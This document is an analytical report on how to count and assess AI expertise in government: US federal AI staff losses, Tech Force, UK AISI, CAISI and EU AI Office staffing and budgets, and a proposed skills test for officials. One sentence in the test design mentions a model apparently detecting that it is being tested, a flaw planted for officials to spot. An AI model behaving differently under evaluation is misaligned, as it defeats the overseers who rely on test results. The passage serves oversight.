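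A count of layoffs would have missed nearly all of these departures, because only about 450 of the technology workers were laid off. Many of the others retired, resigned or accepted "deferred resignation", an offer of several months' full pay in return for leaving. Some told Nextgov/FCW that they had not really left by choice, because managers had threatened them with layoffs or their workplaces had become toxic. The reason for leaving doesn't affect a headcount, so a researcher should start with total departures.

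The newest AI staff were especially exposed to dismissal because federal employees are easier to dismiss during their probationary period, which can last up to three years in some agencies. Brookings notes that agencies had posted at least a quarter of their AI job listings since the beginning of 2024, and that nobody knows how many of the people hired lost their jobs because they were on probation. The share of listings that were recent doesn't show what share of staff were new, however. NSF estimated about 600 AI hires a year in 2022 and 2023, which suggests that roughly 8% of the 7,434 AI workers it counted would have been in their first year.

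Personnel records also lag behind actual staffing. The Partnership for Public Service (2025) noted in *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE* that staff on leave awaiting removal were still counted as active, including almost everyone at the former US Agency for International Development. Zhang (2026) reported in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* that a single monthly update revised the fall in NASA's workforce from 12% to 24%. Researchers should wait several months before treating a year's figures as final.

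Totals for the whole government also differ because some count everyone who left, while others subtract the people who joined. Only a net total indicates how much the workforce shrank. GAO (2026) counted nearly 378,000 departures from 22 major agencies during 2025. OPM's *Workforce Changes* shows a net fall of 258,108 employees between January 2025 and September 2026, with some defence data missing.

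### What US Tech Force has delivered

In December 2025 the administration launched US Tech Force to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. Its first cohort was meant to have 1,000 members. By May 2026 it had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said at an event that "just about 500 engineers" were working in agencies by 17 November (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). OPM says the programme will reach its goal.

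Five hundred people is a real addition, and the figure is much firmer than a target because it counts people already working. It equals about 3% of the net loss of technology workers in 2025. It is not a count of AI specialists, since the government's chief information officer told applicants that there was a place for "anything even tangentially related to tech".

Two-year terms limit how many people the programme can add. If 500 people join every year, it reaches 1,000 people in its second year and then stops growing, because each new group replaces one that is leaving. Some of those leaving may move into permanent jobs. The US Digital Corps, an older two-year fellowship, is designed to lead to one. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) reported on its July graduation. Given the length of the fellowship, most of that class probably joined during the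 2024 hiring drive, so at least some of the people hired then stayed through the cuts.

To widen recruitment further, OPM told agencies in August 2026 to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least a third of outside hires be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Hiring early-career workers can restore headcount quickly, but it doesn't replace the knowledge of experienced officials who have left.

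### How a record hiring year can precede a fall

The hires and departures are flows, and the number of specialists in post is the stock. A simple equation connects them:

*next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − departure rate) + hires*

The number of AI specialists in government grows only if more are hired than leave. Nobody has published all the US figures needed for this calculation, so the table below is illustrative and relies on assumptions.

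The calculation starts with 7,400 AI workers, which is NSF's estimate, rounded. In each of the first two years 4% leave, a rate based on NSF's estimate of 280 departures a year, or 3.8% of its total (though NSF calls this approximately 5%). Hires are set at 600 in 2023, the annual average NSF found, and 850 in 2024, which adds 250 for the hiring drive.

The table assumes that 15% left in 2025. That is plausible because the 19,519 departures were probably less than a fifth of the technology workforce, given that three of the five technology occupations alone had about 103,700 employees in 2023. An analysis by the journal *Science*, reported in The Daily Beast (2026), also put departures at 14% of the government's staff with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and health. The table assumes that hires fell to 150, which makes the ratio of hires to departures about the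 same as among technology workers generally.

| Year | Stock at start | Departure rate | Departures | Hires | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,400 | 4% | 296 | 600 | 7,704 |
| 2024 | 7,704 | 4% | 308 | 850 | 8,246 |
| 2025 | 8,246 | 15% | 1,237 | 150 | 7,159 |

The number of AI specialists is highest at the end of the best hiring year, and a single bad year then reverses all the growth since the start of 2023. A report published at the end of 2024 would have described the policy as successful, even if all its figures were correct.

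The finding that the stock fell in 2025 is more reliable than the finding that it fell below its starting point. With only 150 hires, the stock would have fallen even at the normal departure rate of 4%, because about 330 people would have left. But it would have stayed above its starting point of 7,400 if the departure rate for AI workers was under about 12%, and the actual rate has not been published.

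By the same equation, the government would end 2026 with about 7,370 AI specialists if the departure rate returned to 4%, all 500 Tech Force engineers counted as AI specialists, and agencies hired nobody else. That is roughly as many as it had in early 2023, but as a group they would have less experience.

### Figures that only look like headcounts

Federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. Brookings found that the number of reported uses rose from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025. The inventories measure adoption rather than expertise, and they may overstate adoption. Some of the increase probably came from clearer reporting rules, and some agencies listed ordinary statistical software such as R or Stata as a use of AI.

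The inventories are more useful as a rough measure of workload. Reported uses grew fivefold while the number of AI workers, on the assumptions above, barely changed. More than 85% of the "high-impact" systems already in use in 2025 lacked some of the required risk-management information. That may reflect weak enforcement as well as a shortage of people able to do the assessments, but it suggests that expertise was not keeping up with adoption.

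Hiring blogs pose a different problem because their figures can look more precise than the official ones. AI Talent Report's *AI in Government* (2026) reports that federal AI hires rose 38%, from 4,200 in 2022 to 5,800 in 2025, and cites an OPM annual report without linking to it. These figures do not fit the evidence that can be traced. NSF estimated about 600 AI hires a year in 2022 and 2023, and recruitment was nearly frozen in 2025. The blog also attributes 1,110 of the AI jobs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but OPM's public workforce data leave out the intelligence agencies, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (2026). Figures like these should not be included in a headcount until someone finds the original document.

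### Staff at existing regulators

These American totals don't show how many hires joined bodies that oversee companies, because the task force sorted hires by recruitment route, not by purpose. Strengthening regulation and policy was one of the hiring drive's three aims, but several of the jobs the task force described involved the government's own use of AI. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, was recruiting 50 technologists for work such as border security and making air travel easier.

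The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, would be a natural agency to study next. The government-wide figures do not show how its AI staffing has changed since 2022. OPM's website lets users sort departures and new hires by agency and occupation, so a researcher could track the commission's computer scientists and data scientists from year to year. Those records would miss technologists classified under general policy jobs and would not identify who works on AI. The commission would have to supply that information itself.

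AI specialists at British regulators are harder to count, because the Alan Turing Institute's 2022 study of the regulators' readiness provides no starting headcount. A useful series would record each year, for every regulator, how many employees spend at least half their time examining AI systems, how many of them joined or left, and how many such posts are vacant. The half-time threshold would exclude people such as a lawyer who attends one AI meeting a month, and the vacancy count would show how many posts are budgeted but unfilled.

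National authorities enforce much of the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires each member state to report to the Commission every two years on these authorities' money and staff, and to assess whether both are adequate. The reports could help count AI specialists across the EU if countries counted the same jobs. Otherwise, a country that includes every official who handles complaints about AI would appear to have far more expertise than one that counts only its engineers.

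## Staff, pay and budgets of the specialist AI bodies

Staff at UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office are easier to count than the AI specialists scattered across ordinary departments, because each body is small and has a fairly narrow purpose. But some of the figures for these bodies are much older than they look, and others combine model testers with lawyers, or annual budgets with one-off sums.

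### Britain: from 30 technical staff to more than 100

The early progress reports on the UK AI Security Institute's website show how its staff grew. In September 2023, 11 weeks after starting work, the taskforce that became the institute had recruited an advisory board and several professors from Cambridge and Oxford. By 30 October, less than eight weeks later, it had tripled the capacity of its research team, which implies that the team was very small to begin with. Another 23 researchers had joined by early February 2024, and on 20 May 2024 the institute reported a technical team of more than 30.

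In August 2025 the AI Security Institute said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a Transformer article from that autumn. The technical team had roughly tripled since May 2024, a net gain of about four people a month. Growth seems to have slowed after that, since the institute was advertising "100+ technical staff" by June 2026, but "100+" is a minimum and the true number could have been 101 or 140.

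Net growth also doesn't show how many people left. The team could have grown from 90 to 100 even if a third of the people who knew how to run last year's tests had left.

In January 2026, one page of the institute's website still read "over 30 technical staff", a figure from May 2024. The page looked current because the news list below that text included an item from 22 December 2025. A researcher who copied the figure in January and returned in June to find "100+" would conclude that the team had tripled in five months, although most of that growth had happened by August 2025.

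The remedy is to date a figure by the earliest document that contains it, not by the download date. Other details also go out of date. The institute's directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 30 November, four months after the government announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, but the web page's footer still placed the institute in the science department.

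Whether one counts all 250 staff or only the 90 technical staff makes an even bigger difference. Only 36% of the staff were technical in August 2025. The others include policy, operations and strategy teams, with recruits from the prime minister's office, the national security agencies and start-ups. Some of them contribute directly to expertise as defined here by turning test results into advice that a minister can act on, although they could not run the tests themselves.

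In June 2026, the institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year. It could also award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, and it had priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. This access matters when comparing budgets, because a body without it has to buy its own computing.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, listed as a single sum. Spread over three years, this would add £40 million a year, a rise of about 60%. Over five years, the rise would be 36%. The same package put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab is a separate body, so its funding should not be counted in UK AISI's total, and it may compete with the institute for the same biologists.

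### The United States: what $10 million buys

CAISI's budget is easier to establish than its headcount. The centre received $10 million in each of the three financial years to September 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the centre to grow, put its 2026 funding at about $15 million.

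Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI, which also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. The centre spread the loan over the 2025 and 2026 financial years, which added about $5 million to each. Adding the whole loan to one year's appropriation would give $20 million, more than CAISI had in either year. The loan was for a narrower purpose than the centre's current mandate, mainly to develop good practice for evaluating models and using AI safely in federal agencies.

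For the 2027 financial year, the president asked Congress to give the centre $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese ones, and assessments of AI progress. On 8 November 2026, more than a month into that financial year, ABC News still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

IFP also published a cost model that can be used to estimate how many people these sums could employ. It starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies that by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's accounts, to cover other employment costs, which gives about $350,000 per technical post. At that rate, $10 million pays for at most 28 posts and leaves almost nothing for computing power.

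The model then adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads. To that sum it adds 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing, so each post takes up about $454,000 of the total budget (350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18). The table applies both prices to the sums under discussion and rounds down.

| Annual funding | What it represents | Posts if all of it pays for staff | Posts after overheads, contractors and computing |
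|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation, 2026 | 28 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan, 2026 | 42 | 33 |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" centre | 74 | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 77 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" centre | 240 | 184 |

These figures are estimates of the most people the centre can afford, not of how many work there. The real number could be higher, because junior staff cost less than the model assumes. At a salary of $120,000 and the same multiplier, $10 million would cover 46 people. Other agencies can also lend staff to CAISI without charging for them. The number could also be lower, because senior researchers may cost more than $350,000 each and vacant posts reduce the count. On its 2026 budget, CAISI could not have come close to UK AISI's 100 or more technical staff without borrowing many people.

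IFP's price per post is more reliable than its two scenarios, because anyone can check it against a pay scale and NIST's accounts. The scenarios depend on judgements about how many people each task needs, which IFP made after talking to evaluation organisations and comparing staffing at similar bodies, including UK AISI. The limited centre would run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write baseline standards, but would have little time to work with companies or foreign partners. The equipped centre would do everything that the administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 assigns to CAISI. Its largest cost would be $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and running the tests and monitoring the field would cost another $13.7 million.

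Testing a given model costs about as much in a large country as in a small one, so what a testing centre needs depends little on the size of the rest of the government. A direct comparison of budgets is therefore more useful than IFP's calculation that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain gives its institute. At $1.35 to the pound, the rate that Transformer used in 2025, UK AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, slightly more than IFP's equipped centre would cost.

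Members of Congress have discussed amounts across most of this range. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need.

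### Directors and departures

CAISI has struggled to keep a leader. Its new director lost the job within days in April 2026, and the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and had been a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, so his experience was mainly in managing science. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported a Commerce Department official's explanation that the appointment had been interim from the start. If so, Fall's resignation is weaker evidence of trouble. But the department expected to name a successor within weeks, and in November NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still running CAISI as well.

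CAISI may next lose three senior officials from just below the top. The administration planned to move them to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report of 12 October by the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

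A transfer like this does not reduce the number of experts in government. It may even be useful, if people who understand the tests help officials decide what to do about a model. But CAISI loses expertise. Three people would be about a tenth of a centre with 30 staff, and would take more than a tenth of its experience if they are senior.

ABC News also mentions departures from CAISI but gives no number. Even a few would matter in a body this small. If five people left a team of 30 in a year, it would lose about 17% of its staff, more than the 15% assumed earlier for federal AI workers in 2025.

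UK AISI changed its leaders almost as often, with less sign of disruption. Its former director, Ollie Ilott, became interim director general for AI in the institute's parent department, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. By December 2025 the director was Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The institute still described his appointment as interim in June 2026. By the end of November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were sharing the job. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer since May 2024, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also became security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce.

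The leadership changes at the British institute threatened expertise less, because Ilott and Leung stayed in government and the institute kept several of its senior scientists. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist by October 2024, still held that post in June 2026. Counting only directors would make the two institutes look equally unstable, so a useful record of turnover would also cover the heads of the technical teams and note where each person went next.

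### The EU AI Office: 140 people, about 40 of them on safety

When the European Commission set out the structure of its AI Office in May 2024, it said the office would employ more than 140 people. In June 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

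In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. The later figure of "more than 140" means that it hired fewer people than planned or lost some staff, unless the actual number was nearly 160.

Other figures for the safety unit differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff on 28 July, while a New York Times article from late September gave a figure of about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The gap could reflect a few departures, or some totals may include contract staff or national experts on loan while others don't. For most purposes, "about 40" is precise enough.

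A third figure covers the two units most involved in enforcement, which together had 71 people at the end of July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The safety unit examines how companies manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The other unit deals with regulation and compliance, and subtracting the safety unit's staff from the total leaves it with 30 to 35 people. The Commission expected about 40 more posts to open across both units during 2027.

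If the Commission fills all the new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites that recommendation in calling the office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". Both targets are judgements about a job that nobody had done before, so missing them does not prove that the office is too small. But its workload is growing, because under the EU's "omnibus" changes to the AI Act it also supervises AI products whose maker built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

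The table sets the three bodies side by side.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | About 250 (August 2025) | 22 to 42 posts affordable on IFP's prices (2026) | More than 140 (June 2026) |
| Technical staff | More than 100 (June 2026) | Some of those above | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit (June 2026), plus any in other units |
| Funding | £66 million a year (June 2026) | $10 million appropriated, about $15 million available (2026) | €46.5 million, not an annual figure (cited in autumn 2025) |

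UK AISI has less than twice as many staff as the EU office. The gap in technical staff is probably wider. If between 21 and 40 people in the EU safety unit are technical, UK AISI has at least two and a half times as many, although the 27 "technology specialists" the Commission recruited in 2024 may include some in other units. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the two bodies' mandates as overlapping, but only the EU office has to enforce a law, so it needs lawyers and case handlers as well as testers.

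The funding figures are harder to compare. The €46.5 million figure comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, which compared it with the British institute's initial £100 million. Neither sum is an annual budget, so dividing it by today's headcount would not give a meaningful cost per person.

Headcounts for other countries' institutes are even harder to compare. By November 2026, governments had set up similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Some countries give the work to an existing institution. In February 2024, for example, UK AISI's French partner was Inria, the national computer science institute, which dates from the 1960s. A fair count of new government experts on frontier AI would include only the Inria researchers who moved to that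 work after 2022.

### Why the EU office hires slowly

Transformer's article describes several obstacles to hiring AI specialists at the Commission. Recruitment takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens. The Commission also faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was an unspoken political wish rather than a formal rule. The pool of European specialists is small, and many prefer London or Paris to Brussels or leave for higher pay in the United States.

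These delays affected the most senior jobs. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had been appointed by the end of July 2026. The safety unit also had no head in autumn 2025, less than a year before the office gained its enforcement powers.

UK AISI avoided some of these obstacles. It advertises that it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It also sought help with the civil service's hiring rules in 2024 from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. According to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute approached it because it wanted to hire some of the most sought-after people in their fields.

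Public bodies also recruit from one another. Friederike Grosse-Holz left UK AISI for the EU safety unit, and at least two members of the EU office moved to UK AISI in 2025. Each move counts as a hire but leaves the number of government experts across Europe unchanged, so adding up hires at both bodies would overstate the growth.

### Sixty experts on call

The EU has tried to make up for its small staff with a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported their appointment on 2 June 2026, for two-year terms. They advise the AI Office and national authorities on, for example, how to evaluate general-purpose models and which ones carry systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers. By November, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair, according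 to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

Besides giving advice, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. The office can then evaluate the model concerned and appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. Those members would have access to the model, and to its source code if necessary, and would do the same work as the office's own testers.

The panel has sixty members, more than the safety unit has staff, but the two figures should not be added together because panel members have other jobs. If each gave the Commission ten days a year, their combined 600 days would equal the work of fewer than three full-time staff. Not all of them are model testers, since their fields include industry and the effects of AI on society. The panel is valuable mainly because it gives the office access to a range of specialists.

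### Seniority, pay and skill

UK AISI and its American counterpart both made hiring from frontier AI companies an early performance indicator, according to the Centre for Future Generations article *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. Within three months, the British institute had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at such companies. In a similar time, the American institute had hired Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Combined years of experience is an odd measure, because ten people with five years each would score the same as 50 people with one year each. The indicator also leaves out biologists and security specialists who learned their skills elsewhere. Hiring from the companies also creates a risk to the institutes' independence.

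Senior staff still matter because they can design evaluations as well as run them. As of June 2026, UK AISI's chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The EU safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research institute RAND, and Simon Möller joined it from Google. A famous adviser is weaker evidence of expertise than a senior employee. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, sits on UK AISI's advisory board, but he does not necessarily check its test results.

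Pay affects whether such people will apply. The table shows advertised salaries where they exist, with pounds converted at $1.35.

| Job | Pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, recent posts | $55,000 to $120,000 | Autumn 2025 |
| UK AISI, first strategists, scientists and engineers | £85,000 to £135,000 ($115,000 to $182,000) | November 2023 |
| UK AISI, director | £100,000 to £162,500 ($135,000 to $219,000) | June 2026 |
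| UK AISI, chief research officer | £230,000 to £240,000 ($311,000 to $324,000) | June 2026 |
| CAISI, technical post in IFP's model | $195,200 | 2025 pay scale |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | Often over $1 million, including shares and bonuses | Autumn 2025 |

The first British range comes from The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*, which gave the average London civil servant's salary as about £39,000. Even the lowest-paid job in that range therefore offered more than twice the average. The bottom of the British range was about twice the bottom of the European one, and its top was about one and a half times the European top. These ratios overstate the difference in take-home pay, because EU staff pay very little tax.

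Britain's AI Security Institute departed from normal civil service practice by offering to pay its head of research far more than the person running the organisation. Its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered at least 40% more than the top of the range in its *Director AISI* advertisement. Even the higher salary was less than a third of what a technical employee can earn at a leading company.

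None of this measures skill directly. Higher pay widens the choice of candidates, but a body can still choose badly. Some excellent people accept lower pay because they want to work on public safety or see models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. A body's average pay also depends on its mix of jobs. A machine-learning engineer earns far more than a microbiologist, yet a team that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs both.

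Pay is probably a better guide to how long people will stay. Someone may accept a large pay cut for two years but not for ten, especially if the job adds to their value outside government, as in the model by Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis. Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". If each tour lasted two years, a centre with 28 posts would have to replace 14 people every year to stay the same size, and at any time half its staff would have been there for less than a year.

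A fairer comparison would take one job, such as a research engineer with five years' experience, and record the salary each body offered, the share of candidates who accepted, and how many of them stayed at least two years. If the EU office offered less than UK AISI but filled its posts and kept its staff equally well, its lower pay would not be evidence that its staff were less skilled.

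## Testing what officials know about AI

Staff numbers and salaries are indirect evidence of skill. Researchers can also question officials directly, and in most surveys officials report whether they feel informed or prepared. In a test, they would answer questions with right answers or do work that an expert can mark. Surveys and tests can give opposite results, because how informed officials feel depends partly on how much they think their job requires them to know.

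Officials may feel less prepared as they learn more about AI. Their confidence can also rise without any learning, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may grow comfortable with it and never find out how it fails.

### What officials report about themselves

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked American local politicians the same questions before and after the release of ChatGPT. CivicPulse, a non-profit organisation that surveys officials, drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It received 524 complete responses in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The two surveys had different respondents, so they can show a change in the group but not whether any individual learned something.

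One survey question was whether officials "would feel adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI now. In the preprint by Hatz and colleagues, 52% across both waves felt inadequately informed and 30% felt adequately informed. The published version puts the inadequately informed share at 54%.

These percentages combine answers from 2022 and 2023, so they don't show whether officials' confidence grew. The paper separates the answers by year only in a chart, and its statistical analysis of changes over time leaves out the confidence question.

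With samples of this size, a change of less than about 6 percentage points between the waves would be indistinguishable from noise. The standard error of the difference is √(0.52 × 0.48 × (1/524 + 1/504)), or about 3.1 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin. Hatz and colleagues suggest that the surge of attention to AI had not yet made local officials more confident or better prepared, but they did not test this.

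Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, far more than noise could explain. But an official can come to favour regulation without learning anything about the technology.

The sample excluded state and federal officials, and 57% of respondents thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. They had little reason to study the subject, so their answers can't be used to estimate what the staff of CAISI or a financial regulator know.

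The AI and Tech Talent Task Force surveyed federal staff for its April 2024 report. More than half of the respondents believed their organisation did not have the right positions to build, manage or procure AI. About half reported they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI.

Only 161 people in 36 agencies answered, an average of about 4.5 per agency, and the task force did not explain how it chose them. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The trade publication CIO Dive still attributed the view to around 50% of "federal employees". It also changed "positions" to "staff", although some positions may be vacant.

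Other American surveys also measure how officials feel about AI rather than what they know. American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?* reported that 38% of local government IT leaders felt not at all prepared, and NYSAC's *New Research* described a survey of how comfortable 52 municipal officials in New York State were with AI. Repeating the Alan Turing Institute's 2022 study of British regulators would also show only whether the regulators felt more ready.

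### Why a short quiz is not enough

Replacing questions about confidence with a general knowledge quiz may not help much. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, tried this on a US Navy course that trained people to operate and maintain robots. The first group of 13 trainees took an existing AI literacy test, with questions such as which research field is also a branch of AI. The researchers then dropped 17 questions as esoteric, outdated or off topic. One outdated question was based on the idea that a person could expose a machine by making ironic remarks. They wrote 13 new questions for the next group of 13 trainees.

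After the training, the trainees did better on practical tasks involving AI, but their scores on the general test did not reflect the improvement. Neither version of the test broadly predicted who would do well in a competition at the end of the course. Scores on a set of multiple-choice questions about realistic situations were more predictive, correlating strongly with scores on some of the other competition tasks. In one question, engineers had recorded landing-gear faults in vague terms such as "general maintenance", and trainees had to work out how this would affect an AI model meant to predict failures.

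The evidence is limited because the second competition involved at most 13 trainees and a comparison group of five. With 18 people, an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. The trainees also answered the scenario questions during the competition, so people who tried harder that day may have done well on everything. Still, the result supports testing officials on work that resembles their jobs.

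### A better test, step by step

An independent body, such as a national audit office, could run the test. It would list every post whose holder tests AI models, advises on them or makes decisions about them. It would then choose people at random from each of these three groups, because volunteers would probably be people who already enjoy the subject. Drawing a new sample each year would show the effect of experts leaving and recruits replacing them, which retesting the same people would miss.

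The test could open with 30 factual questions. The setters would have to replace most of them every year, but if they replaced them all, a higher average might only mean that the new questions were easier. They could therefore keep ten questions secret and repeat them each year. These would cover topics that stay relevant, such as why leaked test questions inflate a model's score, and would measure absolute growth in knowledge. The other 20 would cover the past year's developments and show whether officials were keeping up. For example, a government body's score might rise from 50% to 65% on the repeated questions and fall from 50% to 45% on the new ones.

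Test writers should avoid questions on which experts disagree. In one sample question, Bogart and colleagues treat the claim that generative AI deeply understands what it produces as false, but some researchers would dispute that answer. Officials should also state how sure they are of each answer. Those who say they are 80% sure should be right about 80% of the time, so the results would show how far their confidence differs from their knowledge.

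Next, officials would review a technical report on an imaginary model. The test setters would have planted eight flaws in the report. For example, a table might present the best score from 50 attempts as typical, or a chart might leave out runs in which the model seemed to detect that it was being tested. Officials would have two hours to identify the flaws and decide what to ask the company for next.

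The marking has to penalise false alarms, or an official could get full marks by objecting to everything. Suppose the report also contains ten sound passages that a careless reader might question, and the score is the percentage of flaws found minus the percentage of sound passages objected to. An official who finds six of the eight flaws but objects to five sound passages scores 75 − 50 = 25. A colleague who finds five flaws and objects to one sound passage scores 62.5 − 10 = 52.5, and would be more useful to a regulator.

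Officials would also give a probability *p* for each of about 20 events, such as whether a freely downloadable model will reach a given test score by June. A year later, the setters would calculate the penalty (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% gets 0.25 either way. The setters should score forecasts separately and give them less weight than the review. Hatz and colleagues point out that most policymakers have no training in forecasting, and that even experts find new technologies hard to predict.

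Two specialists would mark each review without knowing who wrote it, where the writer worked or what year it was written. Otherwise, markers who expect officials to improve may see improvement that is not there. To hide the year, the test setters would have to use the same imaginary reports in both years and mix the old answers with the new.

A comparison group is necessary because knowledge of AI is spreading everywhere. Officials in similar jobs at government bodies that hired no AI specialists could take the same test. If scores rose by 12 points at a body that hired specialists and by 8 points in the comparison group, the hiring could explain at most about 4 points of the gain. Engineers from AI companies could also take the test, to show how far officials lag behind the people they oversee.

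The test setters also have to decide whether officials may use AI. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) cites a September 2024 survey in which more than half of senior American government workers regularly used AI applications, so a complete ban would be unrealistic. But allowing AI throughout could mean testing the model instead of the official. A reasonable compromise is to ban AI for the factual questions and provide an AI assistant for the review, with a few mistakes planted in its suggestions. Some officials may have little practice at checking AI output. In a survey of local government employees by ICMA, an association of local government managers, 28% said that AI results were rarely or never reviewed.

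### How large a change the test could detect

Suppose the test is marked out of 100 and scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is an assumption that a pilot would have to check. If *n* people take it each year, the smallest change it can reliably detect is:

*smallest detectable change = 2.8 × 15 × √(2/n)*

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, with a 5% risk of mistaking noise for a change. Adding a comparison group of the same size makes the smallest detectable difference about 1.4 times as large, because that group's scores also vary by chance.

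| People tested each year | Smallest detectable change | Smallest detectable difference from the comparison group's change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.9 points | 16.8 points |
| 50 | 8.4 points | 11.9 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 8.4 points |
| 200 | 4.2 points | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points |

Detecting the 4-point effect in the earlier example would take about 440 people in each group every year, far more than UK AISI's whole staff of about 250. The test could therefore detect a modest improvement across many regulators, but only a large one at a single institute.

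The formula assumes that the sample is a small fraction of the group, so it overstates the sampling error when a test covers most of a small body. The EU AI Office's safety unit, for example, has about 40 staff. If 30 of them were tested each year, the smallest detectable change would be about 5.5 points, rather than the formula's figure of about 11. Testing everyone would remove sampling error, but lucky guesses and bad days would still affect the scores.

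### Obstacles

It is too late to test what officials knew in 2022, so the first year's results would have to serve as the baseline. The test could show whether expertise grew from then on, but not whether it grew in the four years after ChatGPT's release.

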